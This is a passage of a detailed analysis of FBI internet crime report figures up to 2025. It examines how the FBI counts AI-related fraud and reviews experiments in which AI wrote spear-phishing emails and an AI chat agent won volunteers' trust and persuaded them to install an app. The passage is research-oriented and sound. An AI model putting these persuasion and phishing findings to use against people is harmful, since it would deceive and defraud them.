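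| 2017 | 301,580 | | $1.4 billion | | $1.8 billion | $4,600 |
| 2018 | 351,937 | +17% | $2.7 billion | about +90% | $3.5 billion | $7,700 |
| 2019 | 467,361 | +33% | $3.5 billion | +30% | $4.4 billion | $7,500 |
| 2020 | 791,790 | +69% | $4.2 billion | +20% | $5.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2021 | 847,376 | +7% | $6.9 billion | +64% | $8.2 billion | $8,100 |
| 2022 | 800,944 | −5% | $10.3 billion | +49% | $11.3 billion | $12,900 |
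| 2023 | 880,418 | +10% | $12.5 billion | +21% | $13.2 billion | $14,200 |
| 2024 | 859,532 | −2% | $16.65 billion | +33% | $17.1 billion | $19,400 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | +17% | $20.88 billion | +25% | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

From 2018 to 2025, only 2020 and 2023 had smaller percentage increases in losses than 2025. The 2025 increase of $4.2 billion was the largest in dollars, slightly above the 2024 increase of about $4.1 billion.

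The table shows 25% growth in 2025, compared with the 26% the FBI reports, because it uses the more exact 2024 total of $16.65 billion. Losses that the FBI lists under a crime type rose 26%, from $16.09 billion in 2024 to $20.30 billion in 2025. 2025 ranks the same with either rate.

Complaints have grown much less steadily than losses. IC3 received about 300,000 in 2010, 2015 and 2017, and more than twice as many in 2020. During the pandemic it received a million complaints in 14 months, according to Security Management's *FBI Logs 1 Million Internet Crime Complaints in 14 Months*, a rate of about 860,000 a year. The annual total didn't reach a million until 2025 because complaints fell in both 2022 and 2024.

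### More complaints or larger losses

Total losses rose 25% in 2025, as the number of complaints grew 17% and the average loss per complaint grew 7%. Between 2020 and 2025, total losses rose fivefold, mostly because the average loss grew to 3.9 times its 2020 level. The number of complaints grew only 27% over that period.

On these figures, most of the growth in total losses since 2020 came from larger losses per complaint, though in 2025 it came mostly from more complaints. Journalists have drawn similar conclusions from single years. When complaints fell and losses rose in 2022, Security Management's *U.S. Internet Crime Complaint Losses Reach Highest Point in Five Years* took this as a sign that individual incidents were becoming more expensive. Axios took the 33% rise in losses in 2024 as a sign that scammers were getting better at tricking people.

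But complaints from the United Kingdom distort the averages. UK complaints rose from 3,970 in 2018 to 216,633 in 2020, accounting for almost half of the worldwide increase over those two years. By 2023 there were 288,355, a third of all complaints, according to the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*. They then fell by nearly two-thirds in 2024 and almost disappeared in 2025.

The drop in total complaints in 2024 came entirely from the United Kingdom. Excluding British complaints, the total rose by 28% that year and by 33% in 2025. The FBI does not publish the losses for the British complaints. If most involved little or no money, they lowered the average loss in 2020 and 2023, and their disappearance then raised it.

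This problem doesn't affect complaints that give a US state or territory. The totals in the next table are sums of the FBI's state figures, and the amounts per resident are adjusted for inflation.

| Year | US complaints | US losses | Loss per complaint | Loss per resident, in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 540,710 | $3.8 billion | $7,000 | $14 |
| 2023 | 516,859 | $10.9 billion | $21,100 | $34 |
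| 2024 | 695,516 | $13.7 billion | $19,600 | $41 |
| 2025 | 920,323 | $18.9 billion | $20,600 | $55 |

US complaints fell slightly between 2020 and 2023, while the average loss tripled. Complaints then rose by 78% between 2023 and 2025, and the average loss hardly changed. This shift is harder to see in the worldwide figures, because the fall in British complaints offset much of the growth in American ones and probably pushed up the average loss.

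Better recording of where people live can't explain the rise of 400,000 in US complaints, because in each of the four years fewer than 45,000 complaints weren't attributed to the United States or one of the 20 foreign countries with the most complaints.

The loss figures are less certain because about $3.0 billion of the 2024 losses were reported without a US state, compared with $1.6 billion in 2023 and just under $2.0 billion in 2025. Americans who left the state field blank may have lost some of that $3.0 billion. If the share of losses reported with a state had been the same in 2024 as in 2025, the average US loss in 2024 would have been about $21,700 instead of $19,600. Even then, the average would show no clear rise after 2023.

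The 2024 increase that Axios described came mainly from more Americans reporting losses, so it does not show that scammers took more from each victim. The totals also do not show whether scammers deceived more people or victims became more willing to report.

The number of very large losses can also grow while the average loss stays steady. In 2025, 12,444 complainants aged 60 and over lost more than $100,000 each, up from about 7,500 in 2024. Their share of all complainants in that age group rose from 5% to about 6%.

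### Why the average loss tripled

Investment fraud explains much of the rise in the average loss between 2020 and 2023. It was a minor category in 2020, with 8,788 complaints and $336 million in losses. By 2023 it had 39,570 complaints and $4.57 billion in losses, and its average loss had tripled from about $38,000 to $115,000.

The average loss per complaint in tech support fraud rose from $9,500 in 2020 to $24,600 in 2023 and $44,700 in 2025. The average for business email compromise rose more slowly, from about $96,000 in 2020 to $123,000 in 2025. Business email compromise's share of all losses fell from 44% to 15% over the same period, although the amount lost to it grew by more than $1 billion.

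Investment fraud accounts for half of the increase in reported losses between 2020 and 2025. Without it, losses still roughly tripled, from about $3.9 billion to $12.2 billion.

### Inflation and population

US consumer prices rose by about 24% between 2020 and 2025, so inflation accounts for only a small part of the fivefold rise in reported losses, which still quadrupled in constant dollars. Adjusting for 2025 inflation of a little under 3% lowers that year's growth from 25% to about 22%. The adjusted growth rates for 2021 through 2024 are roughly 57%, 38%, 17% and 29%, so 2025 had the fourth-highest growth of the five years with or without the adjustment.

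Population growth matters even less, since the number of US residents rose by only about 3% in five years. There was one US complaint for every 620 residents in 2020 and one for every 375 in 2025. Losses per resident roughly quadrupled, from $14 to $55 in 2025 dollars. These averages include children and the great majority of adults, who reported nothing.

The FBI publishes figures per 100,000 people for each state, without adjusting for inflation. The 2025 figures are equivalent to losses of about $93 per resident in California, $26 in Kentucky and $14 in Puerto Rico. Rates can swing widely where populations are small. In the District of Columbia, losses fell from $415 per resident in 2024, when one or two victims probably accounted for most of the total, to $140 in 2025. In Alaska, complaints per 100,000 people jumped from 319 in 2023 to 915 in 2024, then dropped to 434 in 2025.

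Reported losses have grown faster than the amount of stolen money that banks freeze. In 2020, IC3's Recovery Asset Team got banks to freeze $380 million, about 9% of that year's reported losses. In 2025, the share was about 3%. The team's success rate in the cases it handled fell from 82% in 2020 to 71% in 2023 and 58% in 2025. The 2025 rate is not fully comparable with the earlier ones because in April 2024 the team also took over requests to freeze transfers from US accounts to foreign ones.

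### What explained the growth in earlier years

The FBI attributed the surge in online crime in 2020 to criminals taking advantage of people's dependence on technology during the COVID-19 pandemic. That seems reasonable for some crimes, such as undelivered goods or unpaid sellers, where complaints rose from 61,832 to 108,869, as might happen when people shop from home. But only about 28,500 complaints were related to COVID-19, while total complaints rose by more than 324,000. The pandemic could have contributed to other complaints indirectly, but the large number of British complaints makes its effect hard to judge.

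In 2021, losses from investment fraud more than quadrupled to $1.46 billion. This increase accounted for about 40% of the growth in total losses. Increases in losses from business email compromise and romance fraud accounted for another 20% and 13%, respectively.

Investment fraud grew even more in 2022. According to SC Media, losses rose 127% to $3.31 billion, and the cryptocurrency portion rose 183% to $2.57 billion. Investment fraud accounted for more than half of the increase in total losses that year. Complaints fell in 2022 partly because fewer people reported identity theft or problems with online sales, which both involve little money per complaint.

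In its report on 2023, the FBI again named investment fraud as the costliest crime, with losses up 38% to $4.57 billion. The whole increase came from fraud involving cryptocurrency, where losses grew by about $1.4 billion, while other investment fraud losses fell slightly.

In its introduction to the 2024 report, the FBI says that fraud made up most of the losses and mentions cryptocurrency as a way to cheat investors, but it does not single out one cause for the increase in losses. Investment fraud accounts for a little under half of that year's increase, much as in 2025, and personal data breaches for another 17%.

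The reports give better evidence of which frauds grew than of why they grew. Scammers may have contacted more people, become more persuasive or found it easier to move money, and all three could be true. AI is unlikely to explain the fastest growth, which came in 2021 and 2022, mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

### Changes in the categories

IC3 has changed its crime types several times since 2020, which affects comparisons of individual crimes. The changes shouldn't affect the headline totals, which include complaints of every type.

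The most important change is the move from several crime types per complaint to one, which seems to have started with the 2023 data. In the FBI's table for 2020, losses by crime type add up to about $5.0 billion, but total losses were $4.2 billion. The sums also exceed the totals by about $800 million in 2021 and $600 million in 2022, but they are slightly below the totals from 2023 onward. Growth rates for individual crimes from 2022 to 2023, including the 38% for investment fraud, may therefore be too low. The shares of growth given above for 2021 and 2022 are approximate for the same reason.

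The FBI's list of crime types shrank from 33 in 2020 to 26 in 2025. The FBI dropped small categories such as gambling and terrorism, along with misrepresentation, which had 24,276 complaints in 2020. It also merged phishing with spoofing, in which criminals disguise the source of a message or call. These changes make years harder to compare. For example, a chart in the 2023 report gives 300,497 phishing complaints for 2022 and 298,878 for 2023, but only the second figure includes spoofing. The chart shows a drop of less than 1%, but with spoofing included in both years, complaints fell by 7%.

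Charity fraud was on the list of crime types in 2020, missing in 2023 and 2024, and back in 2025 with 662 complaints and $7.9 million in losses. Crimes against children, now a descriptor rather than a crime type, accounted for only about $500,000 of the 2024 losses. These amounts are too small for either change to noticeably affect the growth in losses.

Cryptocurrency losses require a more careful comparison because the descriptors changed. In 2023 there were two, "cryptocurrency" with losses of $3.8 billion and "cryptocurrency wallet" with $1.8 billion. The 2024 report has only one, with $9.3 billion. Comparing the two "cryptocurrency" figures gives an apparent increase of 145% in 2024. Adding the wallet losses to the 2023 figure lowers the increase to 67%, assuming that no complaint had both labels.

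Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over show the largest apparent jump, from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Over the same period, phishing complaints from all ages fell from 298,878 to 191,561. If the figures are comparable, older people's share of these complaints rose from 1% to 25% in two years.

A change in how IC3 recorded or tabulated ages is a much more likely explanation. The FBI's age tables include only about 33,000 of the 193,407 phishing complaints from 2024, but about 152,000 of the 191,561 from 2025. Complaints also jumped in younger age groups, for example from about 1,700 to 19,765 among people in their twenties. Older people may have received more phishing messages in 2025, but most of the recorded increase probably comes from complaints that IC3 would not have listed under any age group before.

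## How the FBI counted crimes involving AI

The 22,364 complaints with IC3's new AI descriptor account for $893 million of the losses reported in 2025. A complaint about an investment scam that mentions AI still counts as investment fraud, although PPC Land presents the descriptor as an alternative to including AI in general fraud categories.

The FBI says a descriptor "relates to the medium or tool used to facilitate crime", but its test for the AI descriptor is whether a complaint refers to AI. If a victim writes, "I asked ChatGPT and it told me this was a scam," the complaint refers to AI, but the criminal may not have used any. Such a complaint would get the descriptor under the AI definition but not under the general one. The FBI does not say which definition its analysts follow, or whether they find complaints that refer to AI by reading them or by searching for certain words.

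### Why the count can be too low or too high

The count misses any use of AI that victims do not mention, and even someone who looks closely may be unable to tell whether AI was used. Sara Prior, who lives in northern California, received an email from a supposed management company offering to arrange a meeting with the rapper Eminem. She exchanged messages with the company for several days and paid it $1,200 in small amounts before she realized it was a scam. It isn't clear whether the scammers used AI, according to Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* The messages she received would probably look much the same either way.

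Melissa Lanning, who runs the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust, a consumer education group, said it is often hard to tell from victims' reports whether AI was involved, according to The Baltimore Focal's *Maryland Cybercrime Losses Surge Past $390 Million as AI-Powered Scams Spread* (2026).

The count can also include crimes in which nobody used AI, and the clearest examples are fake trading bots. The CFTC, the US regulator of futures and other derivatives, has warned that fraudsters exploit public interest in AI by promising huge or guaranteed returns from automated trading. It published the warning on January 25, 2024, according to the law firm Orrick's *Securities regulators issue guidance and an RFC on AI trading scams* (2024). FINRA, which oversees US brokers, published its own warning about AI and investment fraud the same day.

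The CFTC's main example is Mirror Trading International. Its operator, Cornelius Johannes Steynberg of South Africa, took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people over about three years. Customers could join with as little as $100 in bitcoin, and Steynberg guaranteed them at least 10% a month from a trading bot. He used demo accounts from a trading program to create fake customers and balances. The scheme traded very little of the money. Steynberg paid some of it to earlier investors and misappropriated the rest.

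A victim of a similar scheme in 2025 would probably write "AI trading bot" in the complaint, which is enough for the descriptor. Such a scheme needs no working AI, although the promise of AI is arguably a tool of the crime, and the CFTC's list of recent cases goes back to 2019. Mirror Trading took almost twice as much as all the AI-related losses the FBI recorded for 2025, so a few large schemes of this kind could account for much of the FBI's total. The FBI does not say how many of its AI-related complaints concern fake bots.

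Victims can also wrongly assume that a criminal used AI. A person who sends money after a call from a crying "grandchild" may later conclude that the caller cloned the grandchild's voice. This may be true, but callers were deceiving grandparents with a bad phone connection and a convincing story long before voice cloning. As victims hear more about AI scams, they may also mention AI more often, which would raise the count even if criminals' methods stayed the same.

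### AI-related complaints by crime type

The table shows the main crime types among AI-related complaints. The percentages and the rows for other and unlisted types are calculated from the FBI's figures. For example, AI-related complaints made up 6.0% of investment fraud complaints and 7.3% of investment fraud losses.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of the type's complaints | AI-related losses | Share of the type's losses |
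|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech/customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 1.8% | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing/spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
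| Copyright and counterfeit | 63 | 2.6% | $10.1 million | 38% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment/stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million | 5.2% |
| The 15 other listed types | 2,257 | 1.3% | $34.6 million | 1.3% |
| No listed type | 8,868 | 3.7% | $94.8 million | 16% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

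Investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-related losses, so the total depends heavily on the crime type in which fake trading bots are most likely to appear. Only 63 complaints about copyright and counterfeiting mention AI, but they account for 38% of the losses from that crime, probably because of one or two very large claims. Some of the complaints may come from people who believe an AI company copied their work, which would make AI the subject of the complaint rather than a scammer's tool, but the FBI gives no details.

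The average loss in an AI-related complaint is about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, because investment fraud makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

Complaints that mentioned AI had higher average losses than other complaints in some crime types and lower average losses in others. Investment fraud victims who mentioned AI lost about $145,000 on average, compared with $117,000 for those who did not. The average was also higher for AI-related complaints about business email compromise, but there were only 135 of them. It was lower for AI-related complaints about romance and tech support fraud. The investment figures do not show that AI helped criminals take more from each victim.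 People who lost more may have been more likely to mention AI because they wrote longer accounts or tried harder to find out how the scam worked.

People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 AI-related complaints, with losses of $352 million. They mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, including people who gave no age. Scammers may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to recognize it, but the count is not enough to tell which.

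### Two gaps in the AI tables

The 8,868 AI-related complaints with no listed crime type are puzzling, because the FBI says analysts can apply a descriptor only after they select a type. Some may have the unpublished "No Lead Value" label for incomplete complaints.

But that label can't explain all of them, because they have losses of $94.8 million. Their average loss is about $10,700, more than four times the average for all complaints with no listed type.

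The FBI also gives two different totals for complaints with both the AI and cryptocurrency descriptors, although the totals should match. The AI tables list 7,623 complaints with losses of $659 million, while the cryptocurrency tables list 8,712 with losses of $742 million.

The two gaps may be connected. If the AI tables include only cryptocurrency complaints with a listed crime type, the missing 1,089 complaints would be among the 8,868 unlisted ones and would account for $83 million of the $95 million in unlisted losses. The figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, and the FBI may instead have compiled the tables on different days. With either figure, cryptocurrency was involved in most AI-related losses (74% or 83%), compared with 54% of all losses.

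### What the FBI claims about AI

The FBI makes fairly modest claims about AI in the report itself. It says AI can create convincing fake profiles, conversations, voices and videos, often in large numbers. People have manipulated video and audio for decades, it adds, but the technology is now widely available. The FBI also says AI-generated content is becoming harder to detect and easier to make, which lets criminals "potentially conduct successful fraud schemes". Its list of examples is headed "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams".

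These claims describe what AI can do. The FBI does not estimate how many frauds would have failed without AI, and it does not name AI as a cause of the 26% rise in losses. In the report's introduction, the FBI mentions AI only as one of the emerging technologies that cybercrime will continue to evolve with.

The FBI's wording for the labeled complaints varies. It describes the $19 million in romance fraud as having a "likely AI-nexus", the $632 million in investment fraud as having a "reported AI-nexus", and the $30 million in business email compromise as "involving AI". All three amounts match the AI tables, so the FBI used the same test for each. The tables' heading, "AI References", is more accurate.

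Its boldest claim concerns AI that victims do not notice. The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and says the difference demonstrates "that many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". But the difference alone can't demonstrate this. Ignoring false labels, the share of investment losses with the AI descriptor is the product of two unknown numbers:

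share labeled = share in which scammers used AI × share of those in which the victim mentioned it

The result is 7.3%, but the FBI's figures fit several levels of AI use equally well. Scammers may have used AI in every case, with victims mentioning it in 7.3% of them by value, in half of cases, with victims mentioning it in about 15% of those, or in only 7.3%, with every victim mentioning it. Real use would be even lower if some of the victims were describing fake trading bots.

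The same reasoning leads to a strange result for ransomware. People and companies reported $32 million in ransomware losses, none of it in AI-related complaints. If a gap between total and AI-related losses were evidence of unnoticed AI, the evidence would be strongest for ransomware.

The FBI's conclusion may still be right. The FBI says that investment scammers "often" use AI in their conversations with victims, though it gives no source or number for "often". A victim who reads a fluent text message has almost no way to tell whether a person or AI wrote it. If investigators know from seized computers or interviews that most scam groups use AI, then many victims must have missed it, but the evidence for this would be those investigations rather than the gap between the two loss figures.

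SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) takes the inference further and calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a floor only if criminals used AI in every labeled case, and a mention of AI doesn't guarantee that. The true figure is probably higher because victims can easily overlook AI-written text, but that is a judgment about scammers' habits, not a conclusion from the count.

### Stronger claims by officials and the press

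Keith Custer, a supervisory special agent in the FBI's Baltimore office, said that losses had doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion in three years. He acknowledged that some of the increase might be new reporting, but attributed the growth to organized criminal groups that are "now utilizing AI", according to WMAR-2 News' *You're on a hit list*. This is closer to a claim about growth than anything in the report, but Custer mentions organized crime and AI together and does not say how much either contributed.

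Michael Machtinger, deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, made the narrower claim to the Wall Street Journal that AI-created messages can look legitimate even to highly trained people, according to Malwarebytes' *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026). More convincing messages would not necessarily increase losses, since people could become more suspicious at the same time.

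The most direct claim about AI's role comes from Mike Centrella, a former assistant director at the US Secret Service who now works for a cybersecurity firm. According to Straight Arrow, he said the rise in fraud is almost certainly due to AI and that fraudsters were using it on a large scale and at great speed. His experience gives his opinion some weight, but the article includes no measurement to support it.

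In a summary box, Straight Arrow says AI-assisted fraud drove US scam losses to a record $16 billion, a figure from the Federal Trade Commission. The article's only national figure for AI-related losses is the FBI's $893 million. The article also cites a Columbia Bank survey in which roughly 70% of small and midsized businesses reported fraud losses in the past year, up from 35% or 40% in earlier years. A bank executive attributed the rise partly to AI. By contrast, business email compromise complaints to the FBI rose by 16% in 2025, and only 135 of that year's complaints mentioned AI.

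The Baltimore Focal's figures support its claim that investment schemes drove a 62% rise in Maryland's losses, but not its claim that AI-fueled fraud did too. Investment scams accounted for more than $184 million of the state's losses. Marylanders lost $21 million in AI-related complaints, while the state's total losses rose by slightly more than $150 million. Even if Maryland had no AI-related losses the year before, such losses would explain at most 14% of the rise.

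Other stories describe a rise in AI-related scams or losses. There may well have been one, but the FBI has only one year of data and could not have measured it. Government Technology's *The FBI Is Now Tracking AI Scams, and the Losses Are Huge*, a reprint from The Dallas Morning News, cites the report as its source for a rise in AI-related losses, and Malwarebytes lists the drivers behind "the rise in AI-powered scams".

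Many headlines also treat a mention of AI as proof of its use. One example is The Independent's *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the $632 million in investment losses "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, though the FBI does not claim to have confirmed it. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* has a similar headline, but the article accurately describes the complaints as containing references to AI. The headline of Denver7's *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse* gives a larger amount than the FBI counted.

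The FBI's press release may have encouraged some of this by calling cryptocurrency and AI-related complaints "among the costliest", a phrase that HSToday repeated. The claim is defensible, since AI would rank sixth by losses, just below romance fraud, if it were a crime type. But cryptocurrency losses were almost 13 times as large as AI losses, so a headline that combines the two, such as Banner Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026), is true mainly because of cryptocurrency.

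### How much of the growth AI-related losses could cover

Even if all $893 million in AI-related losses were new in 2025, they would account for only about 21% of the $4.23 billion rise in total losses. If AI-related losses doubled in 2025, their growth accounted for about 11% of the rise, or about 4% if they grew at the same rate as all losses.

The same calculation works for each crime type. The last column of the next table shows the largest possible share, which is the share if there were no AI-related losses in 2024.

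| Crime type | Increase in losses, 2024 to 2025 | AI-related losses in 2025 | Largest possible share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $2,078 million | $632.0 million | 30% |
| Tech/customer support | $670 million | $19.5 million | 3% |
| Government impersonation | $392 million | $7.1 million | 2% |
| Business email compromise | $276 million | $30.3 million | 11% |
| Confidence/romance | $257 million | $19.0 million | 7% |
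| Employment | $99 million | $12.6 million | 13% |
| All complaints | $4,226 million | $893.3 million | 21% |

The shares for tech support fraud and government impersonation are surprisingly small, since both crimes often involve a caller who pretends to be someone else and victims might be expected to mention fake voices. Combined losses from the two crimes grew by more than $1 billion, and AI-related complaints can account for at most about 2.5% of that increase. Either AI had little to do with the growth or victims rarely noticed that it was used.

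This possibility is why the 21% is an upper limit only for the losses that IC3 labeled as involving AI. The rest of the increase, about $3.3 billion, equals roughly a sixth of all losses in complaints that do not mention AI. If a sixth of those losses would not have happened without AI, and AI caused no losses in 2024, then AI could account for the entire increase, even though most of the victims never noticed it. The FBI's tables do not rule this out.

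AI could also have caused much less than the losses labeled as involving it. For example, a criminal group might use a chatbot to replace workers who wrote the same messages by hand. AI would then be involved in all of the group's frauds and might raise its profits, but victims would lose no more than before.

The FBI's next report should have a second year of AI figures, if IC3 keeps the descriptor. Readers can then calculate the growth in AI-related losses directly. But part of any increase may come from victims who have read about AI scams and now think to mention them.

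### Growth before generative AI

Losses grew faster in 2021 and 2022, before generative AI was widely available, than they have since. The doubling in three years that Custer described was a slowdown, because losses had nearly tripled in the previous three years, from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022. They grew about 43% a year from 2019 to 2022 and about 27% a year afterward.

Reported losses can grow quickly without chatbots or cheap voice cloning. Whatever drove the earlier growth may have continued, so AI isn't needed to explain the recent growth.

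This argument doesn't rule out a role for AI, though. The earlier surge might have faded by itself, and AI might then have kept losses growing. Smaller totals in the earlier years also made any given dollar increase a larger percentage. In dollars, losses grew more in both 2024 and 2025 than in either 2021 or 2022.

The number of US complaints fits an AI effect better than total losses do, because it rose 78% after 2023, as generative AI tools were spreading. A technology that lets criminals contact more people cheaply might produce that pattern, but so might greater willingness to report or an expansion of the scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Recorded phishing complaints did not rise in 2025, although one might expect cheap AI-written messages to cause a surge. The drop in British complaints may hide an American increase.

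## What AI changes in a scam and what studies have measured

The FBI's count can't show how much AI adds to losses. Researchers have instead sent AI-written scam emails and counted the clicks, had a chatbot befriend volunteers for a week, and played cloned voices to listeners. They have also interviewed people who worked in scam compounds. AI did well in most of the tests, but none measured money lost.

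### Where AI fits into a scam

Scammers have to find a target, make contact, win the target's trust and get the money. Many also pretend to be someone the target knows or respects. AI can help at every stage, but more at some stages than others.

**Finding targets.** Much of the work in romance and investment scams is sorting people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers ask new contacts about their job, family and investment experience, then drop those who have little money or seem doubtful. For scams that begin with a tailored email, AI can do the background research. In a test reported in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), an AI tool produced accurate and sufficient profiles of 88% of the targets. The researchers needed about 23 minutes to do the same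 job by hand. The targets had already given their university and field of study, which made them easier to find.

**First contact.** In *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (December 2024), the FBI warned the public that AI lets criminals write messages faster and create large numbers of fake social media profiles. AI also helps foreign criminals avoid spelling and grammar mistakes that might give them away. According to the FBI's 2025 report, chat generators can quickly produce official-sounding emails that imitate a company's chief executive for use in business email compromise.

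**Building trust.** The FBI says investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that each look unique to the recipient. Romance scammers use it to write profiles and scripts. They can also send AI-generated photos in private chats to convince a target that the person in the profile is real.

**Impersonation.** Criminals can clone an executive's voice to request a wire transfer, or a relative's voice for a "distress" scam, in which the caller claims to need money in an emergency. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams in 2025, but the FBI does not make clear whether this total covers all such scams or only those in complaints that mention AI. Investment clubs use fake videos of celebrities and business leaders, and some criminals appear as executives or police officers in live video calls.

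The FBI's list of further reading on AI includes a December 2025 warning about fake kidnappings, in which criminals use altered "proof-of-life" media to extort victims. In a 2026 update to another warning, the FBI described scammers who pose as IC3 staff and use AI-generated videos to deceive people who have already lost money.

The FBI describes employment scams as attempts to deceive employers. Applicants use a fake voice in an online interview, and their lips may not match the sound. The FBI says these applicants usually want access to a company's network and that little money seems to be lost. Yet it also reports losses of almost $13 million from AI-related employment complaints. Many of these complaints may come from job seekers who paid a fake employer, which is a different crime.

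AI probably changes the payment stage least. Criminals can use it to write the text of a fake investment site, or to get into a bank account with a cloned voice. But fake sites were already cheap. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading platform cost a little over $200. The victim of the scam still has to move the money, and a bank may refuse to send it.

The FBI does not say how common any of these methods is.

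### Clicks on AI-written emails

Most of the experiments concern phishing, probably because clicks are easy to count. In the largest one with emails tailored to each person, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's security training. About 10% of those sent an AI-tailored email clicked the link, compared with about 4% of those sent a generic email, whether a person or AI had written it. When a researcher with expertise in phishing spent seven minutes on each of 100 tailored emails, 24% of the recipients clicked.

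The gap between 10% and 4% overstates the effect of tailoring. The AI could tailor emails only to people with information about them online, while 86% of the generic emails went to people with none. Employees with information online were also more likely to click on generic emails, at just under 6%. Compared with that rate, tailoring raised clicks by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.5. Among the people with the most information online, 6.3% clicked on tailored emails and about 5.5% on generic ones, so the extra detail hardly helped. These corrected figures are rough because they are calculated from groups of only about 100 people each.

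BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, says in its summary *AI Goes Phishing* that the AI emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones. In the paper, 2.4 is the factor by which the human expert beat the AI. BIFOLD also argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the employees had been warned to expect a test and the researchers used only simple AI models that ran on their own computers. Better models would probably be more effective, but the warning is a weaker argument because it may have reduced clicks on every kind of email and left the ratio about the same.

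In the smaller test, Heiding and colleagues sent one email each to 101 people recruited mainly around universities. Fully automated AI emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as emails from human experts. AI emails that a person had checked got clicks from 56%, and an adapted spam email got clicks from 12%.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. A formatting error also changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Those 11 had a click rate of 72%, which implies about 38% for the other 13. The experts wrote one message for a broad academic audience, while the AI wrote a new one for each person, so the tie doesn't show that AI can match an expert who researches every target. Czybik and colleagues tested that directly, and their expert easily outperformed the AI, although the models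 were weaker.

AI was further behind in an earlier test by some of the same researchers. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30–44% of people clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails that followed rules developed by human experts.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. The researchers call these people "compromised", but nobody asked them for money or a password after the click. The study had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but not whether they work better than human-written ones.

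| Test | People | Clicked on AI emails | Clicked on expert emails | Clicked on generic emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 | 11% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | 101 | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 10% | 24% | 4% |

Click rates depend heavily on the setting, so no single test gives a general success rate for AI phishing. People who had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" clicked on more than half of the AI messages, while university staff who had just received a security briefing clicked on a tenth. Comparisons within each test are more useful, and in both of the 2026 tests the tailored AI emails drew clearly more clicks than generic ones.

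Other researchers have asked people to rate messages instead of measuring whether they clicked. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, compared with 3.77 for conventional phishing emails. They found the AI emails less suspicious when the emails included more personal detail. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) covers a similar survey about workplace details in phishing emails. It notes that a message that is cheap to produce is not always convincing, because it still has to fit the recipient's job and avoid details that look wrong. People in that survey knew they were judging fake phishing emails, so their ratings can't show how they would respond on a busy day with a full inbox.

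### A week of chatting with an AI

Phishing accounts for about 1% of the losses reported to the FBI, although a stolen password can lead to other crimes. Investment fraud accounts for far more, and it takes weeks of conversation with the victim rather than a single click. The experiment by Gressel and colleagues comes closest to that situation.

Researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two new partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. Both followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, without any romance. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

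Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed the app the AI recommended and about four (18%) installed the one the person recommended. The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it 70–80% of their messages. Several described it as kind or a good listener. Some briefly suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

The result is striking, but it is limited evidence about professional scammers. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work. Real operators have much more practice, and many face punishment if they miss a quota. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred one app. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out.

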